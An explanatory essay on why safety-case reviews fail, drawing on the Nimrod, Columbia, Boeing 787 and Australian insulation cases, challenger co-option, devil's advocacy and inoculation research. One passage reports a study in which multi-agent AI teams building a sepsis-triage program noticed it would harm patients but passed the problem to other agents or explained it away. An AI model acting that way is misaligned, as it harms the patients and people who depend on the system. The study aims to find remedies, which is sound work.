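Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry and wrote *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Its executive summary, which a training firm reprints as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, traces the fire to three design decisions. The makers installed a hot-air duct in about 1969, added to it in about 1979, and fitted permanent equipment for mid-air refuelling in about 1989. Together these changes let fuel reach pipes at 400 degrees in a bay with no fire suppression system.

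From September 2002, regulations required a safety case for every military aircraft. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, wrote the first two phases of the Nimrod's safety case, and a project team at the Ministry of Defence (MOD) wrote the third. The defence technology company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. The work ran from 2001 to 2005.

Most of those involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* notes that the inquiry described work on the safety case as "archaeological", meaning that people dug up old design documents instead of doing fresh analysis. Nobody at RAF Kinloss, where the aircraft were based, helped write the case, and according to Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, very few people there knew it existed.

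BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", with some hazards in both groups. Many of the open hazards carried only a vague recommendation for further work. Hazard H73, the fire risk from the hot-air duct, was both open and unclassified. This was the danger that probably destroyed XV230, and the safety case correctly listed it as unresolved.

At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that it had finished the job. Haddon-Cave found that the company deliberately did not disclose how many hazards were still open. He has since described the acceptance as taking place "during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon". The MOD team had not read the reports carefully. QinetiQ's representative had not been adequately briefed and asked no intelligent questions, and QinetiQ later signed off the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports.

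The MOD team then assessed the outstanding hazards itself and rated H73 "Tolerable". In November 2004 the hot-air duct on another Nimrod, XV227, ruptured, which Haddon-Cave says should have been a "wake up call". According to Human Factors 101, nobody considered what the rupture meant for the rest of the fleet or for the safety case.

Part of this was deception rather than ritual, but BAE Systems could mislead its customer about the open hazards only because the customer and the adviser hadn't studied the reports. QinetiQ's signature is a clearer example of ritual. QinetiQ would have signed whether BAE Systems had left none of the hazards open or all of them, so the signature should not have changed anybody's confidence.

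Haddon-Cave concluded that a properly prepared safety case would have prevented the accident. This is hard to establish because most of the wreckage disappeared, and the inquiry could identify only the most probable cause. BAE Systems first responded that the cause would "never finally be determined", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. But the company did not defend its work on the safety case. In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), it accepted full responsibility for failings in how it had applied its procedures, and apologised.

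### Would "risk case" be a better name?

Haddon-Cave recommended that the MOD rename safety cases "risk cases", to focus attention on managing risk rather than assuming safety. He also wanted them shorter, easier to understand, written in-house, and drawn up with the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. He agreed with the York University academics John McDermid and Tim Kelly that a case should argue that "the risks are controlled" and show where they are not.

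The best argument for renaming safety cases "risk cases" is the effect on open objections. When a document is meant to show that an aircraft is safe, an open hazard makes it look unfinished, so everyone involved has a reason to close it. People read a risk case largely to learn which hazards are still open.

Rae and Alexander object that Haddon-Cave's proposal to rename safety cases ignores the complication and confusion of renaming an established practice, though they agree that language and intent affect whether a safety activity finds anything. NASA's experience also counts against relying on the name, because shuttle managers used both hazard reports and a formal category of accepted risk to close objections. Haddon-Cave's other recommendations seem more useful because they deal directly with a safety case that the operators had no part in and the adviser hadn't read.

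The MOD accepted 80 of the inquiry's 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases, according to Haddon-Cave's statement *Nimrod Review* (2009). It also created an independent regulator, the Military Aviation Authority. Defence Equipment & Support, the ministry's procurement arm, counts this among the most significant results. A new regulator can refuse a bad safety case, but its existence doesn't show how often it does.

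### Twenty years of shuttle foam

The space shuttle's external tank needed foam insulation because its propellant was very cold. NASA's design rules required that the tank shed no debris, because the tiles that protected the shuttle on re-entry were so fragile that a thumbnail could mark them. On the first flight, in 1981, debris damaged more than 300 tiles so badly that NASA had to replace them. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board later traced the history of one piece of foam, the left bipod ramp, a wedge shaped by hand near the point where the shuttle joined the tank.

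In June 1983, flight STS-7 lost a 19-by-12-inch piece of the ramp. NASA classed this as an in-flight anomaly, so before the next launch somebody had to resolve the problem or prove that it didn't threaten the vehicle or crew. At the review for STS-8, managers closed the anomaly because technicians had repaired the tiles. The review's paperwork contained nothing about correcting the loss of foam.

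The second known foam loss came on STS-32R in January 1990. Engineers suspected that gas trapped under the foam was pushing it off, so they made vent holes in the foam, and managers closed the anomaly at the review for STS-36. This was the best of the closures because engineers changed the tank, but nobody had established that trapped gas was the cause. NASA was still studying the idea in 2003, and the Board's experiments suggested that other mechanisms might be involved.

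Rae and Alexander give another rationale for the closure at STS-36, that tile damage was no worse than on previous flights. They link it to damage on STS-35, which flew after STS-36, so one of the flight numbers must be wrong. Whichever flight it was, the comparison treats earlier damage as the standard, although the design rule allowed no debris.

On STS-50 in June 1992, a piece of foam about 26 by 10 inches came off and caused the largest area of tile damage the programme had seen. Two NASA offices opened anomalies and closed them for different reasons. One called the damage an "accepted flight risk" two days before the next launch. Its Hazard Report 37 gave the cause as "inadequate venting", apparently the problem that the vent holes were supposed to fix. The other office decided that losing foam was not a safety issue.

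Under NASA's definitions, the two closures contradict each other because the same problem cannot be both an accepted risk and no threat. The accepted-risk closure also did not meet NASA's requirement that such a risk be unlikely to recur, since this was the third known loss.

The foam ramp on the shuttle's external tank shed pieces twice more, in 1992 and 1994, but nobody noticed until after the Columbia accident. In October 2002, STS-112 lost a piece that hit one of the booster rockets. NASA's photo analysts recommended classing this as an in-flight anomaly. Managers refused, and instead gave the tank's project office an "action" to find the cause by 5 December, after the scheduled 10 November launch of STS-113. They later moved the deadline until after the planned return of the next flight, STS-107. Spaceflight Now explained that because the foam loss wasn't classed as an anomaly, it didn't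 constrain flight, so launches could continue during the redesign.

At the review for STS-113, the briefing slides contained the conclusion that the tank was "safe to fly with no new concerns (and no added risk)". An accompanying report gave a 99% chance that no foam would come off the ramp area. According to Rae and Alexander, the report left out several known losses, averaged the left ramp with the right one, which had never shed any foam, and treated flights with missing records as flights without losses. NASA already knew of four losses in 111 flights, a rate of 3.6% even if no foam had been lost on any unphotographed flight. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board counted only flights with good enough pictures and found seven losses in 72, or about 10%, including the one on STS-107.

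On 16 January 2003, foam from the ramp struck the leading edge of Columbia's wing during the launch of STS-107. The shuttle broke up on re-entry on 1 February, killing its crew of seven.

By then, each closure relied on an earlier one. The readiness review for STS-107 relied partly on the one for STS-113, which had used Hazard Report 37 from ten years earlier. Rae and Alexander think this "report" was little more than a line in a hazard log. Yet anyone who argued during STS-107 that foam was dangerous would have contradicted a decision that many of the same managers and engineers had helped make one flight before.

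The safe landings were only weak evidence of safety. If one ramp loss in five destroyed a shuttle, four harmless losses in a row would still happen 41% of the time. Landings after tile damage also didn't test what foam could do to the front of a wing. In March 2000, an independent team had told NASA to guard against accepting risk "solely because of prior success". The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that warning among the more than 50 earlier reports it reviewed.

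### The Boeing 787 battery

The main objection on the 787 came from the regulator, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), before it certified the aircraft. Lithium-ion batteries were new to an airliner's main power system, and the FAA set nine special conditions for them. In essence, Boeing had to show that any battery failure would be harmless or extremely unlikely.

Only one documented test supported the belief that a short circuit would stay within one cell, and much of the answer rested on that test. In November 2006 the battery maker, GS Yuasa, caused a short circuit by driving a steel nail through a cell. More than 14,000 similar GS Yuasa cells were already in service, and none had overheated uncontrollably. But the company had run the nail test below the battery's maximum operating temperature, on a development model, with a set-up that didn't fully match the aircraft.

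Rae and Alexander call the chain of endorsements built on this test, from the subcontractor Thales to Boeing and the FAA, an inverted pyramid. Later reviewers could not easily see its weak point, because Boeing's assessment did not identify the assumption about a single cell. Unlike QinetiQ, these reviewers examined what they had received, but to object to the assumption they would have had to notice that the assessment left it out.

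Challenging the analysis would also have been awkward, because a reviewer would have had to say that a process everyone had agreed to was inadequate. The FAA had already approved the plan for certifying the power system, though the plan lacked the detail needed to show that Boeing would meet each special condition.

In January 2013, batteries on two 787s failed within nine days. One caught fire on the ground in Boston and the other forced an emergency landing, but nobody died. The fleet had flown only 52,000 hours, and even one such failure in that time should have been extremely unlikely, based on the figures in Boeing's assessment.

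### "Note that and move on"

In February 2009 the Australian government announced subsidies for home insulation as part of an economic stimulus package. Officials met industry representatives on 18 February, with nobody from the electrical trades present. The representatives raised the risk of electrocution from reflective foil insulation and said people had died installing it in New Zealand.

One industry representative later told the Royal Commission that he had raised safety concerns at a meeting and that the official in the chair had replied, "okay, we will note that and move on". He also said he had the impression that he shouldn't "rock the boat". The minutes don't support his recollection, and the commission thought the official was probably trying to control a divided industry. The officials' later conduct is better evidence. Rae and Alexander point out that the officials did not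 ask for more information about the deaths in New Zealand.

Over the following weeks, summaries reduced detailed discussions of safety, including the New Zealand deaths, to short items about training. Worries about "fraud", which originally covered incompetent installers and poor work, became checks for financial fraud. Until October 2009, auditors inspected fewer than 1% of installations and prioritized paperwork. Officials also assumed that Australia's states would enforce workplace safety, without checking whether they would.

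In the project's risk register, the same concerns were lost in much the same way. The department hired outside consultants and told the minister that there had been a "comprehensive risk assessment". The consultants later said that they had only run the process and had relied on the department to supply the risks. The department said that it had hired the consultants for their expertise.

Four installers died between October 2009 and February 2010. Two were electrocuted while fastening foil insulation with metal staples. After the first death, officials briefed the minister on the electrical hazard but recommended keeping foil in the programme, where it stayed for several more months.

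### Who has to prove what?

In all four cases, somebody knew about at least part of the problem. H73 was in the hazard log, foam had been an anomaly since 1983, the FAA had asked about battery failures, and the officials had heard about New Zealand. People then answered an easier question by establishing that technicians had repaired the tiles, that a test had taken place or that consultants had assessed the risks. The next reviewer saw the closure or approval, but often not how weak the reasons for it were. Reopening the question then meant disputing other people's decisions, which took more evidence than closing it had.

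During Columbia's last flight, managers expected engineers to prove that the foam strike had made the shuttle unsafe, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board. This reversed NASA's rule, which required someone to resolve an in-flight anomaly or prove that it was not a threat.

The choice of rule matters most when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose engineers think there is a one-in-five chance that a strike has done fatal damage, but they can't prove that the shuttle is safe or that it isn't. Managers who require proof of safety will look for better evidence or a way to repair the wing, while managers who require proof of danger will carry on as planned.

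The engineers on STS-107 also had trouble getting proof of danger. They asked for outside images of the wing to reduce their uncertainty, but nobody passed the request on. Their software, Crater, predicted dangerous damage. They believed it overestimated damage, and they were using it well beyond the conditions for which it had been validated, so they relied on their own judgment and concluded that the damage was acceptable. Rae and Alexander note that the engineers were not very confident in this conclusion, but that it sounded more certain by the time it reached the managers. So the managers accepted a doubtful analysis as proof of safety, even though they demanded firm evidence of danger.

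Challengers should still have to prove something, because if any doubt could stop a launch, nothing would ever fly and people would soon learn to ignore objections. A reasonable rule is that the challenger must show that a doubt is credible, and then the author must resolve it or the approver must openly accept it. Doubts about foam were easily credible enough, since foam had already broken tiles.

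### How often does this happen?

These cases show how an objection can be closed without changing the argument, but not how often this happens, because they were studied only after an accident. Investigators who know which hazard killed people can go straight to its entry in the log, but they have less reason to look for hazards that were marked "noted" and turned out to be harmless.

Rae and Alexander cite an estimate by Barton and Rae that in about 20% of accidents, people failed to identify a hazard that a safety activity could reasonably have been expected to find. Because this is a share of accidents, the share of reviews that miss such a hazard could be much higher or lower.

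Some evidence comes from outside the accidents themselves. The foam closures were poor reviews throughout the almost twenty years in which no disaster followed them. Haddon-Cave also looked at military safety cases in general and found that audits tended to examine the process and neglect the substance. He quotes similar testimony from Lord Cullen's inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash, where a former railway inspector said that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" and that people seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

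This suggests that the problem extended well beyond one aircraft or one train. But witnesses described it to the inquiries after a disaster, when people were looking for faults, and neither inquiry measured how often it happened. To measure that, somebody would have to take a random sample of closed objections from projects that ended well, hide the outcomes from the assessors, and ask them how many closures had answered the objection or changed anything.

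## How are challengers co-opted or worn down?

An author can close an objection on weak grounds only if the challenger drops it. Many have reasons to drop it, such as a contract they hope to renew or colleagues they must keep working with. Others never raise the objection, because they have come to see the system as its designers do or because hundreds of pages of reading have left them too tired to notice problems.

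### Who pays the challenger?

Suppose the keypad's manufacturer hires a consultant to challenge its safety case. The manufacturer pays the fee, sets the deadline, and decides which engineers the consultant may talk to and which logs to hand over. If the consultant presses the objection about untrained staff, the launch may slip and the manufacturer may hire someone else for the next review.

If a consultant is paid £50,000 per review and hopes for ten more from the same client, the future work is worth £500,000. An objection with a one-in-five chance of ending the relationship then costs the consultant £100,000 on average, twice the fee for the review. The risk of losing that income can lead even an honest consultant who never does this sum to accept a borderline argument.

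Dependence on clients can weaken reviews even if no challenger becomes more lenient. In a hypothetical group of 20 consultants, ten are strict and block 80% of flawed cases, and ten are lenient and block 20%. Each reviews one flawed case, and clients then stop hiring anyone who blocked theirs. Two strict consultants and eight lenient ones stay in business, so the average chance of blocking a flawed case falls from 50% to 32%.

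Having somebody else pay for a review doesn't solve the problem of knowledge, because most people who know where a keypad, for example, is likely to fail work for companies that make keypads. The Independent Safety Assurance Working Group's *ISA WG Webinar 1* collects answers to audience questions from an October 2020 webinar on whether independence is overrated. One questioner, who had worked on a system for 20 years, worried that the only really competent people were "lost in the supply chain" and asked how a reviewer could use their competence without their conflict of interest. The reply, given as a personal opinion, was that contracts can provide for their support and protect their independence, but that there are "no 'free lunches'".

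A regulator doesn't depend on the developer for its next contract, but it can still feel pressure over the schedule. Regulators often issue a "letter of no objection", which means that they have examined a case and closed their issues with it, while the operator remains responsible for safety. Issuing this letter is probably easier than declaring the system safe. The Independent Safety Assurance Working Group thought the practice reasonable in many ways, but warned that it can lead to weak regulation when a lot depends on getting a system into service.

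### Helping to write the case

Objections raised early take less work to address, so they are more likely to have some effect. If a consultant says in the first month that a keypad trial should include untrained staff, the manufacturer can add a few people to the trial. In the twelfth month, the same objection would require a second trial or a narrower claim, so the whole team has a reason to resist it.

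The consultant also becomes less detached. If the manufacturer adopts the consultant's design for the trial, the consultant ends up judging their own idea. They will probably check that the manufacturer followed the plan, but are less likely to ask whether the plan was good. Over months of meetings, they also absorb the designers' reasoning, and assumptions that would puzzle a newcomer come to seem obvious.

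Suppose a draft safety case contains 100 faults and a consultant's early review removes 60. If the same consultant also does the final review and catches only 10% of the remaining faults, 36 are left. A fresh challenger who catches half of the remaining 40 would leave 20. Without the early review, that challenger would have left 50. In this made-up example, early review is well worth having, even though it makes the consultant a poor final judge. But it would be a mistake to count the consultant's final approval as an independent test.

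Early challengers can keep some of that distance by pointing out faults and leaving the author to find the solutions. They can also log their advice so that the approver knows which parts of the case they shaped. The organisation can give the final review to someone who took no part in the earlier discussions, which takes more resources than the other two precautions but is probably more valuable.

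Evidence on how much independence improves a check is poor. Nuclear safety cases often rely on one person checking another's work, and people commonly assume that a more independent check catches more errors. *The Efficacy of Peer Checking as an Error Capture and Recovery Measure* (2023), a review for Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, examined 40 papers on checking in high-hazard industries. It could neither confirm nor refute this assumption, because hardly any of the papers had looked at it. In many of the checks that papers called independent, the checker was a colleague with similar training who worked nearby. Most of these checks were also of practical tasks such as giving a medicine, which is very different from judging an argument. The case for independent review of safety cases therefore still depends largely on reasoning and accident reports.

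### The dissenter who stays

An organisation can also keep its critics and discount what they say. James Thomson worked on East Asia at the US State Department and the White House from 1961 to 1966, while the United States was expanding its war in Vietnam. *How Could Vietnam Happen?* (Thomson, 1968) describes what happened to officials who had doubts. Some experts lost their place in the discussion as the issue became more sensitive. Other doubters stayed, and their colleagues made them feel at home, which Thomson calls the "domestication" of dissenters. His superior at the White House used to call him "my favorite dove", and Thomson admits that this gave him a considerable sense of dignity and acceptance.

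George Ball, the undersecretary of state, was the most senior example. Once he began to express doubts, his colleagues encouraged him to become the in-house devil's advocate on Vietnam and asked him to speak from time to time as the war escalated. In Thomson's account, Ball felt he had fought for what was right, the others felt they had given his side a full hearing, and the escalation continued. President Johnson is said to have greeted another doubter, Bill Moyers, with "Well, here comes Mr. Stop-the-Bombing".

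A nickname like that lets colleagues explain Ball's objection before they have heard it. If he objects to every escalation, his objection to this one is no evidence that it is worse than the last. Similarly, an answer that an author could always give is no evidence for a claim. Ball's reasons might still be excellent, but his colleagues couldn't tell without listening to them.

Thomson also describes an "effectiveness" trap, in which officials kept quiet about one decision to keep their influence over later ones. Each silence can be sensible, but the same reasoning applies next time, so an official may save influence for years and never use it. A challenger with forty comments on a safety case faces a smaller version of the trap. Pressing all forty would use up the author's goodwill, so the challenger presses the few that seem winnable and may leave out the decisive objection.

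The White House also put its doubters to work on public relations, because they were good at talking to critics of the war. One of Thomson's senior colleagues, with about ten years' experience of Indochina, spent most of his working time on this. Thomson had to prepare a pamphlet called *Why Vietnam*, and fought unsuccessfully to put a question mark after the title. By then the doubters' reputation for independence was helping to sell the policy. A known sceptic's name on the list of reviewers could help to sell a safety case in the same way.

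This is one participant's account. Thomson was on the losing side of the policy debate and wrote while the war was still going on. He is guessing at what Ball felt. He also concedes that things might have got worse faster if Ball had kept silent, and nothing in his account rules that out.

### Israel's devil's advocate unit

Israeli military intelligence created a permanent office for dissent after it misread Egypt's intentions in 1973 and Israel was caught unprepared for war. Al Majalla's *How Israel misread Hamas* describes how, on an investigating committee's advice, the service set up a control department in 1974 to check and contradict other branches' assessments. People call it the devil's advocate, or *Ipcha Mistabra*, from an Aramaic saying meaning that the opposite turned out to be true. Eyal Pascovich notes, in a study abstract reproduced in Red Teams' *The Devil's Advocate in Intelligence*,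 that such an advocate presents the contrary view "sometimes artificially". Colleagues can therefore always suspect that the advocate doesn't believe it.

On 7 October 2023 Hamas attacked Israel from Gaza, killed about 1,200 people and took 251 hostages. The prevailing Israeli assessment had been that Hamas wanted quiet. The head of the IDF's devil's advocate unit had disagreed, according to a letter he wrote that December, which Israel's Channel 12 obtained. The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* reports that he circulated papers on 21 and 26 September, spoke at an annual strategy session on the 26th, and spoke again the next day at a weekly debate before the head of military intelligence. He argued that Hamas would soon start a confrontation because Israel was moving closer to Saudi Arabia and the Palestinian Authority was recovering.

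If the letter is accurate, he raised the decisive objection four times in a week and the assessment didn't change. But he wrote it after the attack, when he had good reason to stress that he had been right. He also seems to have warned of a confrontation in general terms, without specifying an invasion or a date, so a commander who believed him wouldn't have known exactly what to prepare for. Still, the warning was a good reason to re-examine the other evidence. There was plenty, including a Hamas invasion plan that the army called "Jericho Wall" and had held for more than a year.

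The unit had little influence by then. The Cipher Brief, a security news site, says it had shrunk to a handful of staff. Bar (2024), in *7 October*, adds that the army had reduced the number of the unit's officers and lowered its commander's rank, and that the unit had lost its relevance.

Its size and artificial role can't be the whole explanation, though, because officers also dismissed a specialist who hadn't been assigned to disagree. Sergeant "V", of the signals intelligence unit 8200, emailed senior officers shortly before the attack to say that the invasion plan was no longer only on paper. A lieutenant colonel responded to her warnings with "It sounds imaginary to me," according to the Institute for Defense Analyses, an American research organisation.

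The historian Uri Bar-Joseph offers another explanation in Milshtein (2026), *50 years and one day*. He says that in 1973 many people in military intelligence saw the danger and its chief ignored them, whereas in 2023 most of the directorate was wrong. A devil's advocate has few allies in such a place. Other analysts may even have left the doubting to the unit, though nobody has shown this. Milshtein also recalls that senior defence officials gave speeches for the fiftieth anniversary of the 1973 war, shortly before the attack, insisting that intelligence work had fundamentally changed. Having a unit to challenge assessments must have made that easier to believe.

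No official inquiry has settled what part the unit played. Helm's *Will Israelis ever find out what failures led to October 7 rampage?* (2026) reported that on the third anniversary of the attack, Israel still had no state commission of inquiry. The army was still investigating the Jericho Wall plan in July 2026. In the remarks reported in Israel National News' *October 7th massacre* (2026), the investigation's head, Roni Numa, criticised the army's reliance on technology and its failure to understand Hamas, but didn't mention the devil's advocate.

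### Has a devil's advocate ever worked?

According to an article on devil's advocacy from Leiden Security and Global Affairs, the Israeli unit has made an impact several times. In its best-known example, however, its warning went unheeded. In 2006 a Hezbollah missile hit an Israeli navy ship off Lebanon and killed four people. The devil's advocate had argued from intelligence reports that Hezbollah had such missiles, but naval intelligence denied it, so the crew had not switched on the ship's anti-missile system. The case is decent evidence that a devil's advocate can detect errors, but it does little to show that the role changes decisions.

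Successful dissent may be more common than this suggests, because it is hard to see. If commanders act on a warning and nothing happens, the warning looks like a false alarm. Some reports say that Hamas first planned its attack for the eve of Passover in spring 2023 and called it off after noticing changes in the Israeli army's deployment. The army then dismissed its own alert as a false alarm, which may have made officers reluctant to pass on later warnings. Similarly, if a challenge to a safety case leads the manufacturer to relabel the keys, people remember the delay but never see the accident that would have proved the challenger right.

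### Long documents and rare faults

The sheer amount of work can wear a challenger out, as can being right and being ignored. Thomson thought no factor in foreign policy was more crucial or more underrated than the fatigue of senior officials, many of whom had been in their jobs for four to seven years. They skimmed briefing papers in the back seats of limousines. He believed they first lost freshness of thought and a sense of what else might be possible, and a challenger needs both.

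An author can use up a challenger's attention without hiding anything, by making the safety case longer. A challenger with three eight-hour days to read a 300-page case has less than five minutes for each page, including the time it takes to look up the evidence. If the case doubles in length and the deadline doesn't change, that falls to less than two and a half minutes. The difficulty of finding some faults grows faster than the page count. Two claims can each look fine and still contradict each other, as NASA's two closures of the same foam loss did. A case with 100 claims has 4,950 pairs that might conflict, and one with 200 claims has 19,900.

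Research suggests that people are worse at checking than their employers assume. Of the 40 papers that the Office for Nuclear Regulation reviewed, 5 supported the practice, 26 had mixed results and 9 counted against it. These results don't prove that checking fails, because 33 of the papers came from healthcare, many relied on what people reported about their own work, and few tested anything under controlled conditions. Workload was the factor most often blamed for poor checking, followed by competence and divided attention. For example, a nurse usually has to leave a task of her own to check a colleague's medicine.

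The reviewers also point to habituation, in which a person gets so used to a check that they stop noticing discrepancies, and to confirmation bias, which may be worse when a check nearly always gives the same result. In laboratory studies of visual search, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues similarly found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Serious faults are presumably rare in a competent organisation's safety cases, so its challengers get little practice at finding them and have good reason to expect none.

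The direction of the effect probably carries over from these findings to reading an argument, but its size doesn't. Somebody searching an image knows roughly what the target looks like, and it is in the picture. The decisive fault in a safety case may be an unwritten assumption, as with the Boeing 787's battery, so it should be harder to find. But a reader can stop, go back and ask for more evidence, which a person watching a stream of images can't.

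One sensible response is to make fewer checks. The Office for Nuclear Regulation advises reserving independent checks for tasks that matter to safety, because people take checks less seriously when there are too many, and each one adds to the workload. For a safety case, that would mean giving a challenger three days to examine the five claims that the whole case depends on, instead of all 200.

### Reviewers who rely on each other

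Adding reviewers can also make each of them less careful. The psychological explanation that the nuclear regulator's reviewers saw most often in the literature was diffusion of responsibility, where people who share a task each feel less responsible for it. The person doing the work may take less care because somebody will check it, and the checker may take less care because somebody competent did it. The regulator's reviewers used their own judgment to infer these explanations, since most papers didn't mention any psychological theory.

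Adding a second challenger can make a review worse if each relies on the other to catch faults. Suppose one challenger working alone would catch 80% of serious faults, but two who rely on each other would catch only 50% each. If their misses are independent, the pair would catch 75%, and the approver would have a second signature on a slightly weaker review. The adviser who signed off the Nimrod case without reading the manufacturer's reports was an extreme example of such reliance.

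AI agents allow researchers to run the same project dozens of times with and without a team. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) did this with five of Anthropic's models. In one task, the agents had to build a program that reads intensive-care records and decides which patients to treat for sepsis. It had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. The researchers had made these goals impossible to meet together, so the agents had to decide which to sacrifice. A lone agent did the whole job, while in a team a project manager divided it into eight parts, one for each coder.

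Teams of agents running Mythos Preview, the most capable model, caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than lone agents did. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. On a second task, in which a news recommender had to trade page views against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points, and the others ranged from 12 to 17. How a model behaves alone, or in a team on one task, is therefore a poor guide to how a team of its copies will behave on another task.

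To find out why, Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the complete program, noticed that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. Teams of Mythos Preview agents did all three less often than lone agents. Some agents in the teams noticed the harm but treated it as another agent's job or explained it away. Across all five models, lone agents scored 24 points higher than teams on the sepsis task, and adjusting for the three behaviours cut the gap to 4 points.

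That is strong support for diffusion of responsibility, but the adjustment can't prove that the behaviours caused the gap, because the researchers didn't vary them at random. The model that labelled the transcripts also had access to each run's outcome, which may have influenced its labels, even though it had to support them with quotations. On the news task, the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

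The remedies that failed are the ones most organisations would try first. Having a reviewer approve each coder's work did not reliably close the gap, whether the reviewer was a dedicated agent, another coder or the project manager. Instructing the reviewers to think about the safety of the whole system did not reliably close it either. On the sepsis task, neither telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety nor making coders report their concerns to the manager helped enough. A group chat helped some models.

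The best single remedy for the sepsis teams was to make one coder responsible for the safety of the whole system, with the power to change any file. This worked for three of the five models and unevenly for the other two. It became more reliable when the manager also wrote a safety specification before dividing up the work. The specification seems to have made agents more cautious in their own parts, though it didn't make them test more. On a different task, writing consulting proposals, an ethics lead from outside the chain of command raised the ethics scores of Claude Opus 4.1 teams above the lone agent's.

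These agents were building systems, not challenging safety cases, and people may be more willing than AI agents to step outside an assigned task. But specialists often each approve one chapter of a large safety case, and eight sound chapters can still fail to support the main claim. A human challenger who could rewrite any chapter would become an author, so the nearest equivalent to the safety lead is perhaps one named challenger who is accountable for the main claim and can't approve only part of the case.

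### From noticing a fault to pressing it

The detection probability d covers two steps, since a challenger has to notice a fault and then say so. The chance c that the objection has any effect also covers two, because the challenger has to keep pressing after the author's first reply and the approver has to act. If each of these four steps succeeds 70% of the time, only 24% of faults lead to a changed outcome.

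Fatigue, reliance on other reviewers and familiarity with the design mostly make challengers less likely to notice a problem. Dependence on the client makes them less likely to raise it, and less likely to insist if the author's first reply is weak. The effectiveness trap has the same two effects. With domestication, by contrast, the dissenter notices the problem, raises it and may keep raising it for years, but the people in charge grow used to hearing it.

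Which fix is worth making depends on which step fails. Raising the chance of noticing from 70% to 90%, with more time or a shorter document, would raise the 24% only to 31% if the other steps stayed the same. More time to read would not have helped George Ball, who had already seen the problem and said so. A challenger who can stop a launch but has only five minutes to read each page may never find a reason to stop it.

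## Why does answering weak objections make people surer?

Answering easy objections to a safety case may make people surer of it, though it shouldn't. In experiments, people who have seen weak objections refuted often hold on to a belief more firmly when they meet a strong one. People who think they have resisted a strong argument can also become more certain of their opinion, even when the opinion hasn't changed. The first effect matters most in people who write a safety case, and the second in those who approve it. Most participants in these experiments were students giving opinions on subjects such as toothbrushing and exam rules, so applying either finding to safety cases is an inference.

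### Inoculation

In 1961 the psychologists McGuire and Papageorgis compared persuasion to infection. A body that has been exposed to a weakened virus can fight off a stronger one, and they thought people might keep a belief in the face of strong objections if they had already met weak ones. They tested this on cultural truisms, beliefs so widely shared that hardly anyone has had to defend them.

Students read objections followed by refutations for some of four truisms, only supporting arguments for others, and nothing for the rest. A few days later they read a strong attack, and their belief fell least in the truisms for which they had seen objections refuted. The original paper gave too few statistics to calculate the effect size exactly, so Fransen, Mollen and colleagues (2023), in *Sixty Years Later*, estimated it conservatively at about 0.7 standard deviations compared with supporting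 arguments and 0.9 compared with no preparation.

They also repeated the experiment with 679 Dutch students and two truisms, one about the benefits of antibiotics and one about investing in education. On a 15-point scale, the attack lowered belief by 1.40 points among inoculated students, 2.40 among those who had read supporting arguments and 2.22 among those who had read nothing. Inoculated students lost 0.82 points less than those who had read nothing, but part of that difference arose because they started lower, at 12.91 against 13.13. After the attack they scored 11.51 against 10.91, a lead of 0.60 points. For the antibiotics truism alone, inoculation did not reliably protect belief better than no preparation.

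Banas and Rains's 2010 meta-analysis of inoculation experiments found that inoculation increased resistance to persuasion by an average of about 0.4 standard deviations compared with no treatment, and 0.2 compared with supporting arguments. An effect of 0.4 means that the average inoculated person resists better than about two-thirds of untreated people. But inoculation failed in *Inoculating Resolve* (2022), which tested messages meant to protect people's New Year resolutions. The messages made people feel that their resolve was under threat, as the theory requires, but did not protect their attitudes, confidence or intention to carry on.

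For a safety case, it matters which objections an inoculated person resists. McGuire (1961), in *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs*, tested this question on 168 students at the University of Illinois. Some attacks on their beliefs used strong versions of objections the students had just seen refuted, and others used new objections. The table gives average belief on a 15-point scale.

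| What students read first | No attack | Attack using the refuted objections | Attack using new objections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.44 | – | 9.94 |
| Supporting arguments | 13.48 | – | 10.54 |
| Refuted objections | 11.30 | 12.16 | 9.96 |
| Supporting arguments, then refuted objections | 12.40 | 11.68 | 11.30 |
| Refuted objections, then supporting arguments | 12.85 | 11.35 | 11.19 |

Students given supporting arguments had the strongest belief before an attack, but the arguments gave little protection during one. Refuted objections did not raise belief, but they protected it almost completely against stronger versions of the same objections. They did not protect it against new objections on their own. Banas and Rains found protection against new objections across many studies, so this result may be unusual. Some of these averages come from as few as 24 students, so small differences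 between them mean little.

The last two rows most resemble a safety case with a review log, where readers get both supporting arguments and refuted objections. When students who had read both then read an attack with new objections, their belief fell about half as much as it otherwise would have.

### What this could do to an author

Imagine that a challenger says early on, without any data, that untrained staff might misread the keypad. The author replies that the markings follow a recognised standard, and the challenger drops the objection. Six months later, a hospital reports that three new nurses confused the same two keys. The report is a strong version of an objection the author has already refuted, and McGuire found the most resistance to objections of this kind. The author may treat the report as raising a question settled months ago.

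If practising a refutation makes people resist later arguments, a vague early warning could make later evidence less persuasive. Early review finds faults while they are easier to fix, but it would also carry this risk. A challenger could reduce the risk by asking the author to leave the question open until somebody has collected data, so that the author doesn't practise a refutation.

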